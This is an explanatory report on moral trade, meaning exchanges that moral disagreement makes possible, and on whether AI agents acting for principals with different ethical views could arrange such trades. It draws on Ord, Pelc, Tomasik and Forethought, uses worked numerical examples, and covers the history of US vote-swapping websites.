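# Moral trade between AI agents serving principals with different ethical views

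## What moral trade is and why AI agents might do it

Moral trade is exchange that moral disagreement makes possible. Each party gives ground on something it cares about less to gain on something it cares about more, so each prefers the result, by its own standards, to having no deal. Legislators do this routinely when they swap votes. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) set out the theory, and more recent writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether AI systems acting for people with different ethical views could make far more of these trades than people do.

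Ord's leading example is a trade between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of animals in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He enjoys many vegetarian dishes but mostly eats meat, which he finds a bit more convenient. He is also a contractualist, someone who thinks of morality as rules that people could agree on among themselves, and on his version of that view animals do not count. Victoria is frustrated that Paul makes real sacrifices for strangers but not a small one for animals, and Paul is frustrated that she gives the world's poorest people very little. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the agreement at any time, which releases both. Since they trust each other,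 their only check is to ask once a year how the other is keeping up.

Both are pleased with the trade. Paul's change of diet now sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, which he thinks is well worth the inconvenience. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not have given 1 percent of her income for that cause alone. But the trade has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest price. Paul still thinks animals do not matter. The gain comes entirely from the different weights the friends put on the two causes.

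### Ord's definition

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". The moral disagreement has to be what gives the parties a reason to trade. Suppose the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign. They may disagree completely about ethics, and each may think the swap makes the world better. Ord still counts it as regular trade, because one charity needed a car and the other needed a website, and the swap would have made just as much sense if the directors had agreed about everything. A rough test is whether the parties would still have a reason to trade if they shared the same moral outlook.

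The test needs some care when people share a theory that gives them different aims. Suppose Mary and Susan both hold that a person should give a special place to her own family. Their theory directs Mary towards Mary's family and Susan towards Susan's, and Ord counts this as a difference in moral views. Ord says the same of two people who each accept a strict duty to tell the truth themselves but no duty to do anything about other people's lies. Philosophers call such views agent-relative. Much of ordinary people's morality is agent-relative, such as duties to their own children, congregation or country, so a definition that excluded these views would leave an AI agent working for an ordinary person with much less to trade.

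Ord leaves out bargains that people make with themselves, which resemble moral trade but have only one party. For example, Alex longs to see Paris but worries about the climate. Flying there and paying to offset twice the flight's carbon would serve both concerns better than staying at home.

A moral trade is pure if both parties think the result is morally better. Victoria and Paul's deal is pure, even though each of them makes a small personal sacrifice. If two colleagues were each about to give $1,000 to opposing gun control campaigns and agreed to send the money to Oxfam instead, that trade would also be pure. All other moral trades are mixed. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, she would gain morally and the stranger would gain money. On this reading, a donor who pays a charity's staff to do good work they would not otherwise have done is making a mixed moral trade. Mixed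 trades are probably easier to arrange, since only one side needs a moral motive.

Economists count a person's moral preferences among that person's preferences in general, so they see moral trade as just one part of trade. Ord argues that this holds whether moral views are more like beliefs or more like desires, since much of the trade in shares happens only because buyers and sellers believe different things about the future. He finds it striking that so little trade rests on moral differences and that almost no mechanisms exist to support such trade.

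### Pelc's narrower criterion

Ord's definition leaves the line between moral trade and ordinary commerce a little vague. Shoppers who buy fair-trade products or avoid the products of prison labour value those moral features differently from the sellers, but it is unclear whether all of these buyers and sellers are engaged in moral trade. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc proposes a stricter criterion, that each side must care what the other believes and how the other behaves.

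Pelc contrasts moral trade with swapping berries. Someone who likes raspberries is lucky to meet someone who prefers blueberries, because they can trade, and neither wants to convert the other. Victoria is not lucky that Paul thinks animals don't matter, because she would much rather he agreed with her and gave up meat without asking for anything in return. Pelc holds that moral traders generally would each prefer a world in which everybody shared their view and nobody needed to trade, even if the market ran smoothly.

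In the test case, a Jewish colleague works at Christmas and a Christian colleague works on Shabbat, so that each can keep their own holy days. Both are morally better off by their own standards. Pelc nevertheless classes the swap as conventional trade, because neither minds how the other spends a Saturday and each has reason to be glad that the other keeps different holy days. The swap appears to qualify as moral trade under Ord's definition, since colleagues with the same holy days would want the same days off and have nothing to swap.

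Pelc also claims that the stricter criterion fits every example in Ord's article. That looks doubtful, because Ord's truth-tellers need not care about lies other than their own. The two definitions therefore cover different trades, and Ord's is more useful for AI agents because both kinds of deal require much the same knowledge. Software that arranged the shift swap would have to know what each colleague holds sacred and how firmly, much as it would for Victoria and Paul's deal. Pelc's criterion does help show why some deals are hard to police. The Jewish colleague has what they bargained for as soon as the Christian colleague turns up on Saturday, whereas Victoria bargained for Paul's conduct at meals she does not attend, for as long as the deal lasts.

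### Persuasion, voting and shared principles

If Victoria had persuaded Paul to share her view of animals, he would have become vegetarian without being paid. He would probably also have stayed vegetarian, whereas under a trade he might stop when she stops paying. Trade is for people who have not persuaded each other and may never do so. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill distinguish two ways humanity might reach a very good future. Most people might reflect, converge on the right moral view and act on it, or only some people might do so and then bargain with the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill think bargaining is more likely to succeed, though only under the right conditions. One reason is that they doubt whether even superintelligent advisers (AI systems far more capable than any human) would lead people with different starting points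 to the same conclusions.

A trader also doesn't have to respect the other side's values. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems despite the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would remove much of the wildlife to end the suffering. The welfarists can offer to start by removing the insects that the ecologists care about least, even if they see no merit in the ecologists' ideal.

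Voting also settles moral disagreements, but it binds the people who lose. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a majority could ban something it has no particular use for, even if a minority values it very highly. In a trade, the minority could offer something in return, and nobody has to accept terms that leave them worse off than the default, meaning what would happen without a deal. Voting, however, gives a say even to people with nothing to offer, while bargains, as Tomasik concedes, give those with more power more of what they want.

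People can also cooperate because they agree on something. A utilitarian and a Hindu may campaign together for vegetarianism for different reasons, which Ord treats as a local alliance. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of instrumental agreement a modus vivendi, and contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which the parties collaborate "for the right reasons". Moral trade requires less common ground than either. Paul, for example, did not want to stop eating meat until Victoria offered him enough in return.

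*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes using agreement as a guide to what is right, which resembles moral trade but is different. One of its prompts has a language model simulate a negotiation among everyone a situation affects and treat the outcome as the moral answer, ignoring any other notion of morality it has learned. Victoria and Paul's bargain doesn't settle what is right, so it gives Paul no reason to think that eating meat is wrong.

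### Agents and their principals

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that negotiates and acts for a person or group, called its principal. These terms come from the law of agency, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes as concerned with fiduciary relationships among agents, principals and third parties. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and may not, for instance, secretly profit from the work.

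AI developers now use the same terms. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. If Claude negotiates for one person and a different AI agent negotiates for another, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent their interests. So a Claude agent working for Victoria should be honest with Paul about her offer, but getting him good terms would be his own agent's job.

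An agent may answer to several principals at once. Anthropic lists three: itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a shopping agent that works partly for its platform, which has instructed it to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. An agent that matched donors could likewise steer them towards its operator's favourite charities. *AI Agents and the Law* also notes that a developer's own definition of harmlessness can interfere with loyalty to the user. That conflict may arise only occasionally in trades over goods and prices, but it could arise constantly in moral trade, because a developer's idea of harm is itself a moral view and the other side of the trade may share it.

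The main economic argument for using agents is that they lower transaction costs, the time and money spent finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. *The Coasean Singularity?* forecasts a dramatic fall in these costs as agents search, negotiate and transact for people. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisages agents as faithful representatives that negotiate and verify cheaply on our behalf. Simple versions already exist. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for the company's employees after a short chat with each one. Those swaps were ordinary trade rather than moral trade, because they were driven by differences in reading taste.

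Whether easier negotiation would produce much moral trade depends on why there is so little now. If people never find a trading partner, or can't be bothered to negotiate with one, agents should help a great deal. But Tomasik suggests that opposed charities may fail to agree to cancel out their spending for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of negotiating. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and some people may give to political causes mainly to show which side they are on, a motive that leaves them no use for an agent to negotiate such deals.

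### The delegate proposal

Moorhouse and MacAskill, of Forethought, make the strongest version of the claim, about a world that already has superintelligence. In their example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world is better for it. Today people miss such deals because they don't notice them, find them too costly to arrange, or don't trust each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect all of that to change. An enormous number of superintelligent delegates could spend plenty of time working out deals that benefit every side, at a cost that is tiny compared with the gains, and the parties could then bind themselves with "iron-clad contracts".

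For the contracts, they cite a companion essay, MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), which sketches how two countries might have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what those systems would do. Forethought's later piece, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, is more guarded. It argues that many deals about the post-AGI future would not be possible by default, partly because common law typically does not enforce contracts over future income.

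Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the idea of delegates in a few lines and don't say how a delegate would do its work. Victoria and Paul's deal shows roughly what that work would involve.

Victoria's agent would first have to know her values in more detail than "vegetarian" conveys. She might object to animal suffering wherever it occurs, or mainly to taking part in it herself, and Paul's diet would matter much to her only in the first case. The agent would also need to know what she already gives, how much more she could bear to give, and whether there is anything she would refuse to trade no matter what she was offered.

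The agent would then have to find a deal. Victoria was lucky to have a friend who cared about poverty and liked vegetarian food. An agent would have to search among strangers and consider all the things each of them might do or stop doing.

The agents would also have to agree on how to divide the gain. The 1 percent in the story is only one possible figure. Victoria might have agreed to as much as 2 percent, and Paul might have settled for 0.5 percent. Both would prefer any deal in that range to no deal, but Victoria would want a lower figure and Paul a higher one. Ord warns that the parties could lose a considerable part of the possible gain, depending on how they negotiate.

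Finally, both sides have to keep the deal. The friends relied on a question once a year, which would hardly be enough for strangers. The iron-clad contract would help, since it could penalise Paul for secretly eating meat. But it would not show whether Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, in which case Victoria would be paying for nothing. Ord thinks contract law cannot solve that problem, and notes that even Paul may not know the answer.

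## How differences in moral weight create gains

Some invented numbers show where the gains in Victoria and Paul's deal come from. Suppose that, by her own standards, Victoria gains 9 points if Paul gives up meat and loses 3 points for each 1 percent of her income that she donates, after counting some good that she thinks the money does. Paul gains 8 points for each 1 percent she donates and loses 2 points by giving up meat. If Victoria donates *d* percent, she gains 9 − 3*d* from the deal and Paul gains 8*d* − 2.

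| Victoria's donation | Victoria's gain | Paul's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.7 | −1.2 |
| 0.25% | 8.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 6 | 6 |
| 2% | 3 | 14 |
| 3% | 0 | 22 |
| 4% | −3 | 30 |

If Victoria donates 1 percent, she and Paul each gain 6. Below 0.25 percent, the donation is too small to make up for Paul's inconvenience, and above 3 percent, it costs Victoria more than Paul's diet is worth to her. Both gain from any donation between those limits, but they still have to bargain over the exact figure.

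Each person's points are on a private scale, so the two 6s don't mean that Victoria and Paul gain equally. Victoria would give at most 3 percent of her income for Paul's change of diet (9 divided by 3), and Paul would change his diet for as little as 0.25 percent (2 divided by 8). A deal exists because Victoria's maximum is higher than Paul's minimum. These limits depend only on each person's own rate of exchange, so multiplying all of Victoria's numbers by ten would leave her limit at 3 percent. An agent looking for a deal would therefore not have to decide whether animals matter more than the poor, or whether Victoria's feelings are stronger than Paul's.

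An agent would have to get the rates roughly right, however. Victoria's limit is twelve times Paul's, so some deal would probably still benefit both of them even if the estimate were bad. If Paul's diet were worth only 1 point to Victoria, for example, both would gain from a donation of 0.3 percent. But a bad estimate could lead her agent to accept a deal that harms her. If the diet were worth 2 points to her and her agent thought it was worth 9, the agent might commit her to donating 1 percent, which would leave her worse off than without a trade.

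### Comparative advantage

Pelc explains such gains through comparative advantage. Countries benefit from specialising in whatever they can produce while giving up the least of other goods. Similarly, people in a moral trade can most easily offer to change conduct they don't much care about. In Pelc's example, a vegetarian agrees to avoid proprietary software for a year, and a campaigner for open-source software agrees to avoid meat. Each has a "pet issue" and is fairly indifferent to the other's, so each gives up very little to do something the other values highly.

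Neither party has to be indifferent to the other's cause, since only the difference in their relative trade-offs matters. Victoria, for example, also cares about poverty. Two parties can even value exactly the same thing, as in Pelc's example of Norway paying to preserve the Amazon rainforest. Brazil also values the forest, but it is poorer and puts more relative weight on economic development. Pelc expects a trade like this to continue until the two countries put the same relative value on a little more forest. Victoria and Paul's example doesn't show this stopping point because it uses constant rates. In practice, giving up a second 1 percent of income would probably hurt more than giving up the first.

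Pelc also describes an extreme case, a population in which each person cares about a different issue and is indifferent to all the others. If trade were frictionless, these people could do as well by their own standards as a population that agreed about everything, because each person could get everyone else to behave as they wished on that person's issue. This is plausible for diet and software, since the same person can avoid both meat and proprietary programs. It is much less plausible for money, because a dollar that goes to one cause can't also go to another. Pelc concedes that a population united behind one issue might also achieve more by concentrating its efforts.

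The gains from trade depend partly on whether two views can make use of the same resources. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise. But two people who worship different gods may have little to offer each other, since nobody can worship both at once. Either might do better to trade with an environmentalist. People whose views look alike can therefore be poor trading partners. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* similarly distinguishes "easygoers", who care little about what happens in distant galaxies, from "rivals", who want those galaxies for incompatible purposes.

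Funders with compatible views can also share the cost of a project that neither would fund alone. In *modeling moral trade in antibiotic resistance*, a funder should be willing to pay a share of the cost equal to the project's cost-effectiveness divided by the level the funder normally requires. Suppose a project against antibiotic resistance is 60 percent as cost-effective as an animal welfare funder requires, and likewise for a global health funder. Each would reject it alone, but together they should be willing to pay up to 120 percent of its cost. The model assumes that each funder sees no value in what the other would otherwise have funded. If the health funder did value the animal projects that would lose money, it should pay less.

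### Plotting the options

Ord draws the general case as a graph. Each point is an option open to the two parties, whether they act separately or together. A point's height is the option's choiceworthiness (how good it is) on the first party's moral view, and its distance to the right is its choiceworthiness on the second party's view. The points lie close to a rising diagonal if the two views mostly agree, and tend to slope downwards if they conflict.

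Ord sets aside any option if another is better on one view and at least as good on the other. The four options that remain in Ord's drawing make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options from which neither party can do better without the other doing worse.

Ord then marks the default. Options both above and to the right of it are better for both parties, and any voluntary trade should be among them, since either party can refuse a deal that is worse than the default. Two of the four options on the frontier are outside this region. A neutral onlooker would hope that the parties chose one of the other two. An option's distance above the default is the first party's "moral surplus", and its distance to the right is the second party's.

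On a graph with Victoria's gains on the vertical axis and Paul's on the horizontal, the default is at zero for both. The deals form a straight line, along which Paul gains 8 points for every 3 that Victoria gives up. A donation of 4 percent is also on the line, and no other option is better for both of them, but Victoria would refuse it because she would lose 3 points. So a deal can be on the frontier and still be one that no agent loyal to Victoria should accept. (Ord's axes measure moral views alone, whereas these points also count money and convenience. The method is the same.)

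### Adding options when there is no deal

Sometimes no outcome is better than the default by both parties' moral views. Ord imagines two people, here called Ruth and Sam, who are each about to spend a Sunday afternoon on their own moral project. They would achieve much more by working together, but each thinks the other's project is less valuable, so joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. Suppose that teaming up on one person's project is 10 points better than the default by that person's view and 2 points worse by the other's.

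If the same choice comes up every week, Ruth and Sam can take turns. Over two Sundays each gains 10 and loses 2, an average gain of 4 a week. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin, which gives each an expected gain of 4. Uneven odds also work, as long as the chance of working on Ruth's project is between one in six and five in six. But whoever loses the toss has a reason to go home, so the deal needs a way to hold the loser to it.

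Ruth and Sam could also use side payments. To keep the trade purely moral, Ord suggests that one person redirect some of their charitable giving for the year to a charity the other chooses. Suppose that for every $100 Ruth moves from her favourite charity to Sam's, she loses 1 point and Sam gains 3. If they worked on Ruth's project and she moved $300, each would gain 7 points, which is better for both than the coin toss.

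Ord argues that side payments will beat lotteries unless the value of a payment changes sharply with its size. On a graph of each outcome's value to Ruth and to Sam, all the lotteries lie on a straight line between Ruth's project and Sam's, at least if neither minds risk. A line of side payments can start from either project, and its slope depends on how Ruth and Sam value the two charities. If their valuations stay the same whichever way the money moves, the two payment lines are parallel. Unless they have the same slope as the lottery line, one of them runs outside it and offers both people more. With the opposite valuations, Ruth and Sam would work on Sam's project and Sam would pay.

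Ruth and Sam's preferences stay the same throughout, and only the options change. This is encouraging for AI agents, which could consider many weeks, projects and charities at once, while two people with a free afternoon might give up after rejecting the two obvious plans.

### Directly opposed causes

Paul doesn't care whether animals suffer, but trade is also possible when each side is actively working against the other. In Ord's example, Rebecca supports gun rights and her colleague Christopher supports gun control. They redirect their opposing $1,000 donations to Oxfam, a charity they both think well of. If their gifts would otherwise cancel out exactly, both should prefer this, however little they value Oxfam's work compared with winning on guns.

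The donors may not consider their gifts equally effective. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then believes that Christopher's $1,000 would undo only $500 of her gift, so her campaign would be ahead by the equivalent of $500 without a deal. If they made a deal, Oxfam would get $2,000. She should therefore agree if she values a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to her campaign. The same calculation applies to Christopher.

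More generally, if Rebecca thinks her side is *k* times as effective as Christopher's, she gains from the deal only if she values a dollar to Oxfam at more than (1 − 1/*k*)/2 of a dollar to her campaign. If *k* is 4, this threshold is three eighths. It never exceeds one half, because even if she thought Christopher's charity would waste every cent, she would be comparing $1,000 for her campaign with $2,000 for Oxfam. Overconfidence can therefore block some deals, but not those where both donors value the shared charity nearly as highly as their own campaigns.

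Few people seem to object mainly out of overconfidence. Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine redirecting a $100 political donation to a neutral charity if an opponent did the same. Half considered donations to political parties and half considered donations related to abortion. When asked for their main concern, about one in eight said their own side's organisations were more effective. Others may have believed this too, since they could pick only one answer.

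The planned gifts don't have to be the same size. Ord points out that if Christopher had meant to give $10,000, the two could redirect $1,000 each, and Christopher could still give $9,000 to gun control. They could also redirect unequal amounts if both accepted that one charity was more effective, though Tomasik suspects that the side with the less effective charity might not want to admit it.

A bigger complication is that opposed charities are rarely exact opposites. Tomasik notes that Planned Parenthood provides many services besides political lobbying. A pro-life donation doesn't cancel those services, so a donor who values them would lose something the simple sum leaves out. Ord expects such side benefits to be small compared with the donation in many cases. That may be true of pure lobbying groups, but an agent would have to check what a donor wanted the money to do before offering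 to redirect it.

Pelc also gives a simple model of such deals. Each donor's payoff is γ times their party's lead in donations, plus α times the total given to a shared cause, such as public parks. γ measures partisanship, and α measures how much the donor values parks. If both donors give $100 to their parties, neither party gains a lead and both payoffs are zero. If both redirect the money to parks, both payoffs are 200α. Pelc expects stronger partisans to find the deal less attractive, partly because they will suspect that a random opponent cares less than they do. But in the formula, the deal is better than no deal however partisan the donor is.

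Partisanship makes cheating more tempting, and in this model every donor with a reason to make the deal also has a reason to break it. A donor who secretly gives to the party while the opponent keeps the bargain gets 100γ + 100α, which is more than the 200α from keeping it whenever γ is greater than α. A donor for whom γ is less than α would give to the parks even without a deal.

### How polarisation shrinks the room for trade

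Tomasik suggests thinking of a moral view as a list of weights on things like happiness, knowledge and complexity. To score a change, we multiply each effect by its weight and add the results. Suppose a change adds 2 units of happiness and 1 of complexity but removes 1 of knowledge. A utilitarian who gives happiness a weight of 1 and everything else zero scores it at 2. Someone with weights of 0.94 for happiness, 0.19 for knowledge and 0.28 for complexity scores it at 1.97.

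A moral trade is a package of changes that scores positively on both parties' lists of moral weights. Rebecca and Christopher have opposite weights on gun control, but they can trade because both put a positive weight on helping the poor. In principle, such a package exists unless one list is the exact opposite of the other, though the parties may not be able to carry it out.

Pelc argues that political polarisation pushes people towards exactly opposite views. Pelc worries less about people moving further apart on a single issue than about separate issues merging into one. A conservative, Pelc writes, could once care intensely about economic freedom while holding moderate views on social questions. As religion, culture and policy line up behind the two parties, people adopt their opinions as a bundle, and even climate change and vaccination have become partisan. The vegetarian and the software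 campaigner could trade only because neither cared much about the other's issue. If both issues became partisan, and the two belonged to different parties, they would have little left to exchange.

The same thing could happen to Victoria and Paul without either caring less about their own cause. Suppose that vegetarianism came to signal support for Victoria's party, so that Paul would lose 12 points by giving up meat rather than 2, and that giving to the foreign poor came to signal support for Paul's party, so that Victoria would lose 9 points for each 1 percent she gave rather than 3. Paul would now want at least 1.5 percent and Victoria would offer at most 1 percent, so they would not make a deal.

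Deals between direct opponents would also be harder to make, because they depend on a third cause that both sides like. Such causes still exist in the United States. Using the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American attitudes, Pelc found that public health, animal welfare and conservation were among the issues least tied to party. Some trends also create new opportunities for trade. If Norwegians who once cared only about working conditions in Norway start to care about conditions in Brazil, they have a reason to offer Brazil something in exchange for better labour standards.

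Pelc's argument is theoretical. The surveys measured whether people would accept a deal, not how the number of possible deals changed as polarisation grew. If the argument is right, agents that could search widely would help most in a polarised society, because people with an unusual mix of views would be valuable partners and hard to find. But the agents could not create a shared cause for two people who disagreed about everything.

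It is unclear whether trade itself could reduce polarisation. In an early draft of *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc told some respondents that a supporter of the other party had accepted a hypothetical deal, then asked how valid they thought that party's views were and whether they would work with such a person on a paid online task. Hearing about the deal seemed to make people slightly warmer towards the other side, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pelc is more optimistic in the later version, which suggests that trading may foster political tolerance. This optimism doesn't appear to rest on a new survey, since both versions describe two experiments with about 4,300 people in total.

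### Compromise instead of a contest

Without a deal, Victoria and Paul would carry on as before, but the deep ecologists and animal welfarists in Tomasik's example would fight. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better), which would let the winner impose its values on the whole future. Each side scores a victory at 100 and a defeat at zero, so if they are evenly matched, each has an expected score of 50.

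They could agree instead that the welfarists will eliminate only 60 percent of the wild animals that suffer, keep some members of every species, and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as victory. Each side would then be certain to get 60 percent of the value of victory, instead of an expected 50 percent.

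The gain comes from diminishing returns. The ecologists care most about large, majestic animals and the diversity of species, so they can get much of what they want from a fraction of the wildlife. Tomasik draws the possible compromises as a curve that bulges outwards, and the possible contests as a straight line from total victory for one side to total victory for the other. The gap between the curve and the line is what the two sides can gain by not fighting. In Tomasik's example, the curve is E = 100 − W²/100, where E is the ecologists' score and W is the welfarists', and both sides could score nearly 62.

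The same curve shows how power affects the terms. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning, they would refuse anything below 80 and the welfarists would refuse anything below 20. Possible deals would range from 96 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists to 80 and about 45. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the default, would give the welfarists about a third of what they want and the ecologists just under nine tenths. The weaker side would do considerably better than by fighting, but its weakness would still get it worse terms. Both sides would therefore have a reason to improve their odds before negotiating.

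The deal depends on both sides having similar beliefs about those odds. If two evenly matched sides each thought they had a 65 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 65, and no point on the curve gives both that much. Tomasik lists disagreement about the odds as one possible reason animals fight when they could size each other up and divide the prize. AI agents might reduce this problem if both sides trusted the same forecasts, but each side would still have an incentive to exaggerate its strength.

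Some opponents would gain nothing from compromise even if they agreed about the odds. Tomasik imagines one party that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, with the paperclip party twice as powerful. If neither minds risk and fighting uses up no resources, dividing the resources two to one is no better for either than fighting with two-to-one odds. That changes if someone invents a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The staple party can then offer to make some paperclips, without making fewer staples, in return for more than a third of the resources.

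Compromise can be worse than a gamble for some agents. Tomasik describes an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of the matter used. Half the available matter would give this agent a quarter of the maximum value, whereas a 50 percent chance of getting all the matter has an expected value of half the maximum. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

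### Views without meaningful numbers

Ord's graph can be used even by the many people who would say their moral views don't come with scores. Ranking the options is enough to find the frontier and the options that are better for both parties, so the distances between options don't matter. Victoria only has to prefer the whole package, with Paul vegetarian and 1 percent of her income gone, to the default, and she can do that without knowing that Paul's diet is worth 9 points.

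Lotteries and continuous side payments require knowing how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. To decide whether a one-in-six chance is good enough, Ruth has to weigh how much better than working alone her own project would be against how much worse Sam's would be. Ord notes that many moral theories would completely reject the idea of measuring such differences. Someone who holds one of these theories could still agree to alternate Sundays, since that only requires ranking it against the other options, but an agent would have no sound basis for choosing lottery odds on that person's behalf.

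Some views also allow for incomparable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose Paul values both traditional family meals and help for strangers but thinks they have no common measure. He might be sure that a 1 percent donation is worth the change of diet, sure that 0.1 percent is not, and have no answer about 0.4 percent. This differs from a tie between 0.4 percent and the default, which a slightly larger donation would settle. If the two are incomparable, Paul may have no answer about 0.41 percent either, and his agent would then have no exact minimum donation to discover.

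Ord says that the basic point of the graph would still hold, though less elegantly. The 1 percent deal is still better than the default for both friends. But an agent could rule out fewer options, because it can reject one in favor of another only if the parties can compare them. A cautious agent would propose only deals that Paul clearly preferred to the default, or would go back and ask him. An agent that had to score every option would have to make up a score for the 0.4 percent deal, and might commit Paul to a deal he had never judged to be an improvement.

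The lack of a common scale also makes it hard to say how much good moral trade could do overall. Ord writes that if every moral view implied that trade would make the world 10 percent better, that would be a kind of definitive answer. If the percentages differed, there would be no clear way to average them. A large network of agents could count the deals it had made and the principals who preferred the results to the default, but it could not add Victoria's 6 points to Paul's to get a total gain.

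## Moral trades people have made or tried without AI

Legislators probably make moral trades more often than anyone else. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power. The senator votes for several of the government's major bills, and in return the government adopts the policy the senator cares about most.

Legislatures suit such deals because the members know one another, usually vote in public, and will need each other's votes again. Ord points out that two people who trade votes on two bills have to trust each other only until both have voted. An AI agent could search more combinations of bills than a party's negotiators can, but finding and trusting partners are not the main difficulties in a legislature.

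People outside the deal can lose, though. Suppose Ann and Ben swap votes on two bills, and each gains 4 points by their own standards while their colleague Cal loses 10. Ben and Cal then make a similar deal that hurts Ann, and Ann and Cal make one that hurts Ben. Each legislator has gained 4 points twice and lost 10 once, so all three are 2 points worse off than if nobody had traded. Political scientists call this the paradox of vote trading. If each outsider had lost only 6 points, all three would have finished 2 points ahead, so whether vote trading does harm overall depends on the bills. Legislators rarely write these deals down, which makes the real losses hard to measure.

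The public may disapprove of moral trade. Pelc explained legislative vote trading to some survey respondents, expecting this to make moral trade seem normal, but they became less willing to swap donations, though their reluctance is not evidence about the effects of such swaps.

### Swapping votes across state lines

Some voters tried trading votes in the 2000 US presidential election. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there, so a vote matters far more in a swing state than in a safe one. Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, had no chance of winning, but 5 percent of the national vote would have qualified his party for federal funding. A Nader supporter in Florida who preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush could agree to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Texas voted for Nader. The Gore supporter's vote would otherwise achieve nothing, because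 Bush was going to win Texas anyway. The swap would leave Nader's national total unchanged and give Gore an extra vote in Florida, where it might decide the election.

Coppock (2018), in *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, credits a Slate article by Jamie Raskin, then a law professor and now a member of Congress, with encouraging vote swapping. Websites such as Nader Trader soon appeared. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Porter v. Bowen* (9th Cir. 2007), another site, voteswap2000.com, opened twelve days before the 2000 election. It matched 5,041 people in four days and put them in touch by email. Its owners told users that a swap was "just a friendly agreement", and they could not check where users lived, whether they had promised the same vote to several partners, or how they finally voted.

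Then California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, wrote to the owners calling the site criminal and threatening to prosecute. They switched off the matching at once. So did the owners of a similar site, votexchange2000.com, who had not received a letter. Officials in Oregon and Minnesota also considered swapping illegal, while those in Maine, Michigan and Nebraska did not. When a lawyer pressed Florida's secretary of state, Katherine Harris, to name the relevant statute, she replied that "a vote is to be voted, not traded or swapped," Orlando Weekly later reported.

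Nobody knows how many of the matched voters kept their promises. Bush won the election, and Nader fell well short of 5 percent.

The websites' owners sued, and in August 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that Jones had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judges distinguished swapping from vote buying, which states may ban, because a vote seller makes a private profit while a swapper gets only a slightly better chance of the election result they want. The judges agreed that people could have lied about their state, their intentions or the number of swaps they had made. But California had no evidence that anyone had, and it had not shown that milder measures, such as asking for a voter registration number, would fail. Demos, which represented the plaintiffs, reports in *Victory for Internet Political Speech* that the court later refused to rehear the case.

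Ord slightly overstates the ruling when he says it declared these services legal. The ruling binds only federal courts in California and the other western states and territories of the Ninth Circuit, and it left open whether a state could require identity checks. It also protects swaps made "honestly and without money changing hands", so an agent could not add cash to make up for a deal being slightly unattractive to one side. California conceded that two people could lawfully swap votes without a website, so the legal risk fell on the intermediary. Today that would probably be the company running the agents.

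One of the court's reasons is also weaker now. The judges thought widespread fraud unlikely because a cheater would have to email each victim separately and get their agreement, with no way to automate the work. AI agents can now hold thousands of such conversations at once, so a state that wanted to restrict automated swapping would have a better argument than Jones had.

### The shortage of partners

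In 2004 the shortage of partners was more visible. *One reason votepair.org hasn't paired many voters*, a blog post from shortly before that year's election, reports that the website VotePair had matched 2,300 pairs and had 19,700 people waiting. Most of those waiting supported the Democrat, John Kerry. Kerry's supporters far outnumbered those of minor parties, and more people lived in safe states than in swing states.

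The post also attributes the shortage of swing-state partners to the one-for-one exchange rate. A Kerry supporter in a safe state gave up a vote that could not affect the result and got one that might. The swing-state partner's party ended up with the same national total as before, so the partner gained only if they cared whether Kerry won. The post suggests letting minor-party voters ask for one and a half, two or three votes in return. Even at three votes each, the 2,300 minor-party voters would have needed only 6,900 partners, which would not have cleared the queue, so the higher rate would also have had to attract new minor-party voters. Twenty years later, the organisers of Swap Your Vote offered two safe-state votes for each swing-state vote for Kamala Harris, and The Intercept (2024) reported that more than 8,000 voters had joined.

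Agents could help here by finding the terms on which each voter would swap and by replacing partners who stop responding. One VotePair user commented on the post that they had called off a deal after their match didn't answer three emails. But agents could not fix a shortage of Green voters in Ohio.

### Whether a swap changes a vote

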